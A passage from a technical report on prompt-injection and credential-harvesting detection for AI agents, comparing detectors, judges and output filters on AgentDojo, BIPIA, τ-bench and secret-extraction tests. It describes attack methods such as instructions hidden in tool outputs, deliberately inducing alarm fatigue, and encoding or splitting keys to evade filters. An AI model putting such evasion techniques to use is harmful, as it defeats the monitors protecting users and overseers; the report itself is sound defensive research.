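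A layer can also use two thresholds on the same score. It might drop outputs that score very high and only log those in the middle range. Each threshold needs its own false-positive limit, because wrongly dropping an output has different consequences from wrongly logging one.

### Approval fatigue

Asking the user needs no security staff, but at the 0.25 percent in the table, only about one prompt in 40 would concern a real injection. If 2,500 people share the 25,000 tasks, each of them sees a false prompt about every ten days and a real one about once a year. They would still have to read the real one carefully after seeing dozens of false ones.

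People don't seem to review coding agents' permission prompts carefully. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 percent of them. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they read plans more closely. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the comparison is weaker evidence about security than it seems.

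Stronger evidence comes from what users do to avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 user reports partly to how users reviewed the agent's actions. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

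All this evidence comes from prompts about ordinary actions, which appear far more often than an injection warning would. A rare warning may get more attention, but none of these sources tested that. It is still safer to ask less often and show the user more when asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways to ask less often. One is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Anthropic says this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. The other is to have the user approve a whole plan instead of each step.

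Attackers can also cause fatigue on purpose. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should try an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. Someone who can email an agent could likewise send many harmless messages that look suspicious. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic does not account for such messages.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to a reviewer

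A layer could avoid most of these interruptions if it decided the clear cases itself and passed only the doubtful ones to a reviewer. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at eBay on 47,611 items. They compared four detectors: the two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a judge, and Jev, a model TypeSafe AI trained to return reliable probabilities. GPT-5.5 also acted as the reviewer for the other three. They fixed all prompts and settings on separate data before the main test.

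| Detector | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at default threshold | False positives at default threshold | Items sent to the reviewer to miss at most 1% of attacks | False positives at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.8% | 92.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 8.4% | 82.9% | 13.0% | – | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% | 91.9% | 40.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.3% | 92.5% | 43.7% |

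At a 1 percent false-positive rate, no detector caught more than one attack in eight, and Lan and colleagues conclude that none could safely block on its own at a low false-positive rate on this test. GPT-5.5 had the highest AUROC, 0.897 against 0.871 for Jev, but Jev caught more attacks at 1 percent false positives, so a developer with a strict limit who chose by AUROC would have picked the wrong detector. At their default thresholds, both Prompt Guard models flagged a larger share of the harmless items than of the attacks.

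The mix of test items accounts for some of this. Attacks made up 88.2 percent of the items. About 86 percent of those attacks came from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and other content, while nearly all the harmless items came from another benchmark, PIDS-Bench. The detectors therefore had to separate attacks in one style from harmless text in another. With 5,630 harmless items, a 1 percent limit allows 56 false alarms. The test also included 89 harmless prompts written to contain attack-like words, so a detector that gave most of them high scores would have reached that limit on them alone. Liu measured much higher detection rates for the same Prompt Guard models on agents' tool outputs.

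Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer works only if the detector gives uncertain scores to the attacks it would otherwise miss. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 1.1 percent. Lan and colleagues then raised this average to 28.7 percent with temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes scores more or less extreme by a factor fitted on separate data. But temperature scaling keeps the items in the same order, so it caught no additional attacks at the default threshold and did not change which items went to the reviewer first.

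Jev's training did not solve the problem either. Compared with the corrected Prompt Guard 2 (86M), Jev was slightly better on one measure of how closely probabilities match outcomes, nearly equal on another, and clearly worse on a third.

Even if a detector's scores match the actual probability of an attack on a test set, they will be too high where attacks are rarer. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of attacks and harmless items, and nine in ten items that score 0.9 are attacks. In the 100,000-output service, harmless items outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1. If attacks and harmless items each keep the same distribution of scores, the odds that an item scoring 0.9 is an attack fall from 9:1 to 9:9,999, or less than one in a thousand. A rule such as "block anything above 0.9" would then block almost only harmless outputs.

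To reduce misses to 1 percent, Lan and colleagues sent a growing share of items to the reviewer, starting with the most uncertain. The system could miss only about 420 of the 41,981 attacks, so the reviewer also had to check items that the detectors confidently called harmless. As a result, the share exceeded 91.8 percent for all three detectors. It could be higher or lower on real traffic, because this test had an unusual mix of items. A human reviewer with time for 0.05 percent of items could check only a tiny fraction of that share.

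The high false-positive rates at that point are largely due to the reviewer's threshold. The researchers chose one at which GPT-5.5 missed no attacks in its calibration data but flagged 98.6 percent of the harmless items. A more lenient threshold would raise fewer false alarms, but at its default threshold GPT-5.5 missed 17.1 percent of the attacks in the main test, so the miss rate would be far above 1 percent even if it reviewed every item. Lan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they did not test whether the missed attacks would have succeeded against an agent.

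They also illustrate how to weight the two kinds of error, counting a missed attack as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. This weighting gives a further check on the limit for the 100,000-output service. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the ten daily attacks total 1,000 units without any layer. A layer that detects 65 percent of them at 1 percent false positives leaves 3.5 misses, or 350 units, and adds about 1,000 units of false alarms. The total is then 1,350 units, so the service would be better off without the layer. At 0.1 percent false positives the total falls to 450, and the layer reduces total harm as long as its false-positive rate stays below about 0.65 percent.

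If a missed attack were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the same layer would be well worth running even at a 1 percent false-positive rate. But the reviewer would still have time for only 50 alarms a day, so the developer would have to respond to flags differently or keep the rate to 0.05 percent.

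## What injection detectors catch when false alarms are kept low

The reviewer in the example service can handle about one flag per 2,000 tool outputs, a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent. Researchers usually measure detection at a rate of 1 percent, twenty times higher, so most of the detection rates below are higher than the service would get. Even at 1 percent, a detector that catches most injections on one test may catch almost none on another. These tests all use static attacks, and detection falls further when attackers adapt.

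### Four results for Prompt Guard 2

Prompt Guard 2 is the small classifier in Meta's LlamaFirewall. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that the larger version (86M) detects 97.5 percent of attacks at 1 percent false positives. They tested it on a private set of English prompts, some harmless and some using jailbreak techniques, such as telling a model to disregard earlier instructions or to play a character that has no rules. The prompts come from different datasets than the training data, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the score. But the attacks are of the kind a user might type directly, whereas an agent's detector mostly screens emails, records and web pages.

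The same paper includes a test that is more relevant to agents because it is closer to the work they do. AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which an agent carries out 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the tool outputs. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran Prompt Guard 2 over recorded AgentDojo runs of ten language models. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 17.6 percent without a defence to 7.5 percent with Prompt Guard 2, so the classifier flagged about 57 percent of the attacks that had worked. It also stopped about 1.5 percent of the harmless tasks that the agents had completed.

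Liu tested the same classifier on AgentDojo's tool outputs and on two other benchmarks, τ-bench and BIPIA. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It contains no attacks, so Liu took some from InjecAgent, a separate public collection, and added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. BIPIA tests whether language models obey instructions hidden in the material they are working on, and Liu used its emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

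| Test | Form of the attacks | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's private set | Prompts that use jailbreak techniques | 97.5% |
| AgentDojo | Open commands to the model inside emails, calendar entries and other records | 69.4% |
| τ-bench | Instructions added to product names | 57.9% |
| BIPIA | Requests inserted into emails, tables and coding answers | 10.4% |

Much of the drop follows from what Meta built the classifier to detect. The first Prompt Guard was built to flag any text that might change an agent's goal. According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, this caused too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about what the user had asked for. They therefore limited Prompt Guard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques. AgentDojo's attacks use similar wording, so the classifier still catches most of them. Most of BIPIA's attacks, however, do not tell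 the model to override anything.

In Liu's results, Prompt Guard 1 flags 31.9 percent of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and Prompt Guard 2 flags 0.6 percent, both at their default thresholds. But when both are set to 1 percent false positives, Prompt Guard 1 catches 36.0 percent of BIPIA's attacks, more than three times as many as Prompt Guard 2.

The improvement does not show up in AUROC, the overall ranking score. On Meta's English prompts, the older classifier scores 0.987 and the newer one 0.98, but at a 1 percent false-positive rate the older one catches only 21.2 percent of the attacks.

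Even within AgentDojo, detection rates depend on how the attacks are worded. Prompt Guard 2 catches 69.4 percent of attacks that use three of the benchmark's templates and 78.8 percent of those that use five others. Liu also set a separate threshold for each test, using the same harmless text that was used to calculate the result, which favours the detectors.

### Fifteen detectors and two judges

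Liu ran the same tests on fourteen other classifiers and on two general-purpose language models used as judges. The table shows each detector's false-positive rate at its default threshold and its detection rate at 1 percent false positives.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
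|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
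| TestSavant-L | 3.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 34.0% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
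| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen judge (7B) | – | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge (8B) | – | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Six of the fifteen classifiers catch at least 60 percent of the AgentDojo attacks, and five do so on τ-bench. Only Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 reach 60 percent on both, and none of the three catches more than 38 percent on BIPIA. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 exceeds 60 percent by less than one percentage point, and because the AgentDojo test has only 432 injected outputs, its true rate could easily be below 60 percent.

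Neither judge catches 60 percent of injections on both agent benchmarks, although each received the user's request as well as the tool output. The Llama judge's 55.3 percent on AgentDojo is particularly uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 27 to 75 percent. The test has only 585 harmless outputs, so a 1 percent limit allows about six false alarms, and a few high-scoring harmless outputs can move the threshold a long way. At its default threshold, the same judge catches 87 percent of injections but flags 11.8 percent of harmless outputs.

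Giving the user's request to Sheltron, a small classifier, did not help either. Sheltron can accept the request as an additional input, though its documentation does not describe this use. With the request, its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1 to 9.0 percent, and the share of harmless τ-bench outputs it flagged rose from 4.4 to 69.7 percent.

### Which results carry over to another test

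Developers who pick a detector from a published ranking may find that the order is different on other text. Liu compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the detectors identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. When detectors are ranked by detection rate at 1 percent false positives, the correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01. PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo.

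Detector rankings on the two agent benchmarks are slightly more similar, with a correlation of 0.28. About 64 percent of detector pairs are in the same order on both, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. With only fifteen detectors, this result is consistent with either no relation or a moderate one.

The ranking of detectors by false-positive rate carries over much better. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks is 0.67, which means that about five in six pairs of detectors are in the same order on both. But the rates themselves can differ widely. Prismor flags 6.5 percent of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2 percent on τ-bench, while Prompt Guard 1 drops from 31.9 to 4.8 percent. A developer can use someone else's test to rule out the worst detectors, but not to predict how many false alarms a detector will raise on a new agent.

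False-positive rates on ordinary prose are a poor guide to how often a detector will flag harmless tool outputs in an agent. ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but on AgentDojo it flags 30.1 percent of harmless tool outputs and would block 69.1 percent of harmless tasks.

The format and tagging of tool outputs account for some of these false alarms. AgentDojo returns records as lists of labelled fields. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate in one AgentDojo test fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, with almost no change in detection. Sheltron takes a tag stating where a text came from. It flags 85.6 percent of harmless τ-bench outputs with a generic tag, but only 4.4 percent with the tag for tool results. A developer should therefore check both settings before rejecting a detector. Even without the labels, though, PIGuard catches only 3.0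 percent of AgentDojo attacks at 1 percent false positives.

### What the training data explains

PIGuard and Horizon-Labs are the only two of the fifteen detectors whose developers publish enough about their training data for an audit. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. These were complete emails, tables and coding answers, some with attacks and some without. None of the attacks in Liu's main test were among them, but the test attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of content, so the test still resembled PIGuard's training data. When Liu included the attacks that PIGuard could have been trained on, its score rose only from 95.1 to 97.9 percent.

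PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, it caught 52.1 percent of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8 percent of those containing other attacks. Training on the attack text gave it no visible advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

The Horizon-Labs detector leads on both agent benchmarks. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu checked the main agent-related sources of that training data and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs similar in form to those they were trained on.

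That explanation fits these two detectors well, but the sample is small. Sheltron's developers say they also trained it on agent inputs, yet it catches 95.2 percent of attacks on τ-bench and only 20.1 percent on AgentDojo. Training on tool outputs in general evidently doesn't guarantee good detection on a particular agent's outputs.

Overlap with training data can affect even a score of nearly 100 percent. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* that their small guard model for Russian and English text misses only 4 of 4,417 Russian injections. They also disclose that at least 27.1 percent of that test set overlaps the training data. The overlapping items alone cannot explain the result, because detection on the rest would still be 99.9 percent even if all four misses were there. But the rest may closely resemble the training data, as the unseen BIPIA attacks did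 for PIGuard. The test set also contains no harmless text, so it cannot measure false alarms. Across all the benchmarks they ran, the model wrongly flags 26.8 percent of harmless items.

### Attacks that nearly every detector misses

BIPIA groups its attacks by what they ask the model to do, and Liu found that the hardest to detect are those that ask for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA material, catches 93 percent of them. Prompt Guard 1 is next best at 39 percent, and every other approach catches at most 20 percent.

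Among the other groups, the approaches miss different attacks. Sheltron catches 87 percent of the attacks that change how the model answers the user's own question, for example by making it reply in an encoded form, but only 16 percent of one group of attacks on code. The Qwen judge catches 61 percent of that code group and 1 percent of the attacks on the answer. Liu asked the judge about unrequested actions, which may not have seemed to include a change to the form of the answer. The judge might catch more of these attacks with a different question, but Liu did not test one.

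Missing a request for a harmless task does little damage in itself. But these attacks instruct the model without any of the usual warning phrases, and an attacker could word a harmful request just as plainly. Attacks that change the answer also matter to a developer whose agent summarises documents, because they can succeed without the agent calling any tool.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

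Detectors that rely on warning phrases also tend to flag harmless text that contains them. The PIGuard researchers measured this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts they wrote using words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore" and "system". They designed PIGuard to avoid flagging such prompts, but it still flags harmless records like the password confirmation described earlier. NotInject tests one cause of false alarms, and a good score on it doesn't show how a detector handles tool outputs.

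NotInject contains no attacks, so researchers have to combine it with another dataset to measure detection. Akinrele and Gowda did this in one of the four tests in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). They used 694 prompts to train several detectors, including a simple model based on word frequencies and two larger language classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The table gives the detection rate at 1 percent false positives, averaged over three rounds of training.

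| Test | Harmless prompts | Attacks | Word frequencies | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training sources | 40 | 109 | 27.6% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 | 384 | 11.1% | 43.6% | 33.7% |
| Injections and NotInject | 339 | 339 | 23.2% | 11.1% | 35.2% |
| Qualifire's injection benchmark | 1,993 | 1,993 | 3.8% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

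DeBERTa exceeds the 60 to 70 percent detection target on prompts from the sources it trained on, but catches less than 10 percent of attacks on the largest of the other tests. On Qualifire's benchmark, none of the detectors that Akinrele and Gowda trained reached 48 percent detection even at 10 percent false positives, so loosening the limit that far would not have met the target. The highest score in the table is also imprecise because its test has only 40 harmless prompts. A 1 percent limit then allows no false alarms, so one unusual prompt can determine the threshold.

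The NotInject results varied greatly with the training sample. DeBERTa's 35.2 percent has a standard deviation of 19 points across three training runs on different samples of the same data. When Akinrele and Gowda gave the word-frequency model extra signals for phrases such as requests to override instructions, its detection on this test dropped from 23.2 to 1.1 percent. The signals were meant to help the model recognise attacks, but they probably also raised the scores of NotInject's harmless prompts.

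Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a security toolkit that uses the ProtectAI v2 classifier. On the NotInject test, it caught no attacks at a 1 percent false-positive rate and one attack (0.3 percent) at a 5 percent rate. The 1 percent limit allows three false alarms, so at least four harmless prompts must have scored at least as high as every attack. On Qualifire's benchmark, it caught 33.3 percent of attacks at a 5 percent false-positive rate, more than any other detector in that comparison.

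These tests cover prompts rather than tool outputs, and one uses requests for harmful content instead of injections, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how well detectors would work in an agent. However, the size of the differences between tests is consistent with Liu's results, as is the low detection in the eBay test, where no detector exceeded 12.5 percent at the same false-alarm limit.

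### Detection below 1 percent false positives

Liu's tests are too small to show how detectors perform at the reviewer's false-alarm limit of 0.05 percent. Even across the 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench, that limit would allow less than one false alarm.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) measured detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent in *PromptShield*. Like Axelsson, they start from the fact that harmless traffic far outnumbers attacks. The imbalance is even greater for a company that screens everything sent to its model, since that includes ordinary chat. People chatting with a model have little reason to inject instructions into their own conversation, so nearly every flag on that traffic would be false.

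Jacob and colleagues built a benchmark from chat messages, application prompts and known injection techniques, then trained a detector on one part and tested it on another. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, their detector caught 65.3 percent of the attacks, and the best existing detector, Meta's first Prompt Guard, caught 9.4 percent.

This result is the best support for a target of 60 to 70 percent detection at a strict false-positive limit, and its false-positive rate of 0.1 percent is only twice the reviewer's limit. But it would be unwise to expect the same result in an agent, because the developers used their own benchmark, which has no tool calls and takes its training and test data from the same collection. PIGuard's results show how far detection can fall when the text changes.

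### What pattern matching catches

Pattern matching takes little enough compute to run on everything, and its published scores can look similar to those of trained classifiers. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested a set of rules from prompt-shield, the author's own open-source tool, which is separate from the PromptShield benchmark. The rules caught 63.0 percent of 8,276 attacks from three public collections that had not influenced the rules' design.

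| Attack collection | Attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection templates | 200 | 64.0% |
| Two attack families from Garak, a vulnerability scanner | 5,968 | 55.2% |
| InjecAgent tool responses | 2,108 | 85.2% |
| All three | 8,276 | 63.0% |

The overall figure falls inside the target range, but it combines very different results. Munirathinam reports average detection of about 92 percent for attacks that openly override instructions, about 99 percent for attempts to send data out, and about 37 percent for injections that read like ordinary requests. In one InjecAgent group, the rules caught 38.8 percent of harmful instructions that contained no override phrase, so harmful requests can also be missed when they are plainly worded. Garak supplies 72 percent of the attacks, so the overall figure mostly reflects one tool's choice of tests.

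Munirathinam checked false alarms for the Open-Prompt-Injection test on eight harmless prompts and found none, but eight prompts are too few to tell a 1 percent rate from a 10 percent rate. In separate tests, the rules flagged 3 of 339 NotInject prompts (0.9 percent). They flagged 11.3 percent of harmless AgentDojo tasks and caught 17 of the 35 attacks. On another small collection, which included many paraphrased attacks, they caught 1 of 60 attacks.

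A developer can extend the rules to recognise synonyms, but this brings back false alarms. Munirathinam added a component that compares text with known attacks and allows for synonyms. It raised detection on the paraphrased collection from 1 to 14 of the 60 attacks, but it also raised false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13 (a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent before and 3.8 percent after).

### Judging behaviour instead of text

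AlignmentCheck, the other injection defence in LlamaFirewall, tries to avoid the problem of wording by looking at what the agent does. After each step, a language model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, the action it has just chosen and its stated reasoning, and decides whether the action serves a goal other than the user's. In one AgentDojo run, a user asked the agent to read two people's websites and send them feedback. AlignmentCheck passed the visit to the first site and flagged the next visit, which was to an address the user had not mentioned. The two checks took about 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

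Neither AlignmentCheck nor the judge in Claude Code reads tool outputs directly, but only AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning. That reasoning can reveal an attack, for example when the agent explains that a website told it to transfer money. It could also expose AlignmentCheck to the attacker's argument if the agent repeats it.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on 600 simulated scenarios, half of them with attacks. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it detected over 83 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 17.6 to 2.9 percent, so it flagged about 84 percent of the attacks that had worked, compared with 57 percent for Prompt Guard 2. Together, the two flagged about 90 percent. The researchers count an attack as prevented if either check flags the run at any point, even if the harmful action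 came first, so some of these attacks might have succeeded in a live system.

AlignmentCheck reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 47.7 to 43.1 percent, so it stopped nearly one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have finished. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe this loss as minimal or modest, but at that rate the example service would wrongly stop about 2,400 of its 25,000 daily tasks. That is far more than the 2.5 percent false-positive rate in Meta's own scenarios would have suggested. Abbasi and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten alerts would be real at a 2 percent attack rate, which also suggests that AlignmentCheck is not ready to block on its own.

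Its instructions tell the judge to pass actions related to the user's goal and to assume nothing is wrong when in doubt. These rules limit false alarms, but they could let through an injection that changes only the recipient of an email the user asked for.

### When 60 to 70 percent is realistic

The table groups the measurements by type of detector. For the recorded AgentDojo runs, detection means the share of successful attacks that the detector flagged.

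| Type of detector | Test | Detection | False positives | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen small classifiers | AgentDojo tool outputs | 0.5–82.2% | 1% | Liu |
| Fifteen small classifiers | τ-bench tool outputs | 2.9–100% | 1% | Liu |
| Fifteen small classifiers | BIPIA | 0.4–95.1% | 1% | Liu |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Direct jailbreak prompts | 97.5% | 1% | Chennabasappa and colleagues, its developers |
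| PromptShield classifier | Its own benchmark | 65.3% | 0.1% | Jacob and colleagues, its developers |
| RoBERTa and DeBERTa | Injections and NotInject | 11.1–35.2% | 1% | Akinrele and Gowda |
| RoBERTa and DeBERTa | Qualifire's benchmark | about 10% | 1% | Akinrele and Gowda |
| Two language models judging text | AgentDojo and τ-bench tool outputs | 54.3–78.3% | 1% | Liu |
| Two language models judging text | BIPIA | 8.3–14.9% | 1% | Liu |
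| AlignmentCheck, judging behaviour | Simulated agent scenarios | over 83% | 2.5% | Chennabasappa and colleagues, its developers |
| AlignmentCheck, judging behaviour | Recorded AgentDojo runs | about 84% | 9.7% of completed tasks | Chennabasappa and colleagues, its developers |
| Pattern matching | Three attack collections | 63.0% | No adequate measurement | Munirathinam, its developer |
| Pattern matching | AgentDojo tasks | 48.6% | 11.3% | Munirathinam, its developer |

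A detection target of 60 to 70 percent is achievable at a 1 percent false-positive rate when the attacks are openly worded commands in tool outputs and the detector suits that kind of text. Several free classifiers reach this target on at least one agent benchmark. A developer still has to test the candidates on the agent's own outputs, because good results on AgentDojo did not reliably predict good results on τ-bench.

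A 65 percent target can also be too low for those same attacks. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2 percent of attacks on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench, with almost no false alarms at its default threshold. If a detector like that works equally well on the developer's own data, the target would let a clearly worse detector pass.

The target is too high for injections that read like ordinary requests, unless the developer has a detector trained on very similar material. Most approaches catch well under half of these injections, and many catch fewer than one in five. The email agent's target in the earlier example was 65 percent for each type of attack, and probably no detector available today would meet it for this type. PIGuard's 95.1 percent on BIPIA suggests that training on the agent's own kind of content could greatly improve detection, but only of attacks similar to those in the training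 data.

None of these studies shows that a detector can catch 60 to 70 percent of injections in tool outputs at the reviewer's false-alarm limit of 0.05 percent. Horizon-Labs and Prompt Guard 2 raised so few false alarms that they may come close to this target on openly worded attacks, but confirming that would take a much larger sample of harmless outputs than Liu had.

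## What a 90 percent credential-harvesting target can rest on

A stolen credential can be easier to detect than injected text. An attacker can word injected text freely, but the developer may know a credential's format, location or even exact value in advance. A 90 percent target is therefore modest for some kinds of credential harvesting, though no public test appears to measure detection of other kinds.

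### Four events under one name

Credential harvesting covers at least four events, and a security layer has to look for each in a different place:

- The agent reads a file that holds secrets, such as a private key. The layer can see this in the tool call or in the operating system's record of opened files.
- A secret appears in an outgoing message or tool call. The layer can search the text before it leaves.
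- A web page or message asks the agent or its user for a password. No secret has moved yet, so the layer has to judge the request itself.
- The user installs a skill written to steal keys. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads when a task calls for it, and a scanner can examine the package before installation.

Each event needs its own target because the harmless cases differ as much as the attacks. For example, a layer that monitors secrets files must not flag an agent for using the right key to deploy a website, and a layer that classifies password requests must not flag ordinary login pages.

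### Keys in known formats

Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, and a private key file starts with a standard header line. A scanner can search outgoing text for these patterns. Some scanners also flag strings whose characters look random.

Most of the evidence on such scanners comes from source code, where developers often leave keys by mistake. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on 818 public code repositories. The tools have changed since, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much detection depends on the type of secret. The table covers three of the nine scanners and counts a secret as found if the scanner reported it anywhere in the repository.

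| Type of secret | Number | Gitleaks | TruffleHog | GitHub's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private keys | 2,800 | 99% | 59% | 33% |
| API keys | 641 | 75% | 33% | 38% |
| Authentication keys and tokens | 537 | 56% | 58% | 48% |
| Database and server addresses | 66 | 41% | 98% | 67% |
| Passwords | 60 | 85% | 17% | 23% |
| All types, including some not listed | 4,457 | 88% | 52% | 36% |
| Precision | – | 46% | 6% | 75% |

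Gitleaks detected nearly 90 percent of the secrets overall, but almost two thirds of the secrets were private keys. Without them, its detection rate would be 69 percent. More than half of its alerts were false. GitHub's scanner had the best precision of the nine tools but missed almost two thirds of the secrets.

Basak and colleagues traced many false alarms to loose patterns that matched placeholders such as "testkey", and to randomness checks that flagged harmless identifiers. Scanners missed secrets because some lacked a rule for a particular service's keys and others skipped whole file types.

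The 85 percent figure for passwords is probably too optimistic. The test set contains only secrets that matched one of 761 search patterns, so it excludes any password that matched none of them. A password with no fixed format can be any word or phrase, and a scanner may be able to recognise it only from the surrounding text.

Newer tools do better on narrower tasks. *AssetHarvester* (2024) describes a tool that follows data through a program to find the strings the program uses to log in to a database. The tool found 90 percent of 2,114 database secrets with 92 percent precision, while none of the nine older scanners reached 41 percent. This supports a 90 percent target, but only in source code, because an email that contains a password has no program for the tool to follow.

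*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.985 for a small language model trained to separate real secrets from lookalikes. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and a score that high means the model found at least 97 percent of the real secrets in the test set. However, pattern matching had already selected all 3,000 test strings, so a model used this way can remove false alarms but cannot find secrets that the patterns missed.

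None of these tests used agents' messages or tool calls. An attacker can also have the agent encode a key or split it across messages so that it no longer matches its usual format.

### Secrets the system already holds

If the system stores the secret, the filter can compare outgoing text with the actual value. This works even for passwords with no fixed format, and a long random value almost never appears in harmless text by chance. The filter should catch every unmodified copy that passes through it. It cannot detect a secret that the system does not store, such as a password a colleague once emailed.

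In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested nine defence configurations, including a filter of this kind. They put an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code in a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model. A second language-model system then tried to extract these secrets by chat. It sent ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds, using the results to write better ones. In total, it made more than 20,000 attacks.

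The leak score ran from 0 to 1, and each exposed secret added 0.3. In the table, a severe leak is a score of at least 0.9.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Full disclosure in round 9 |
| Fixed patterns and a language model screen the user's message | Severe leak in round 39 |
| The system prompt forbids revealing credentials | Severe leak in round 49 |
| Tags mark the user's message as data | Severe leak in round 84 |
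| The system prompt ranks its own rules above the user's message | Severe leak in round 247 |
| Security rules stand at both ends of the system prompt | Severe leak in round 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Minor leaks in 23 of 5,000 attacks |
| Separate code blocks replies that repeat text from the system prompt | No leaks |
| All defences, including the output filter | No leaks |

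Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, which is true of each such defence on its own. However, the combination without the output filter never scored above 0.1. A single secret would have added more than that, so the combination leaked fragments of the instructions but no complete secret.

The output filter, which runs in application code outside the model, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the number for each of the two configurations with a filter.)

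This result is weaker than it looks because the filter and the scoring both search for exact text. A reply that encoded or reworded a secret could have passed the filter and been scored as no leak. The attacking system also used the score to decide which messages to develop, so it was unlikely to develop messages that produced such replies. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded output can evade both checks.

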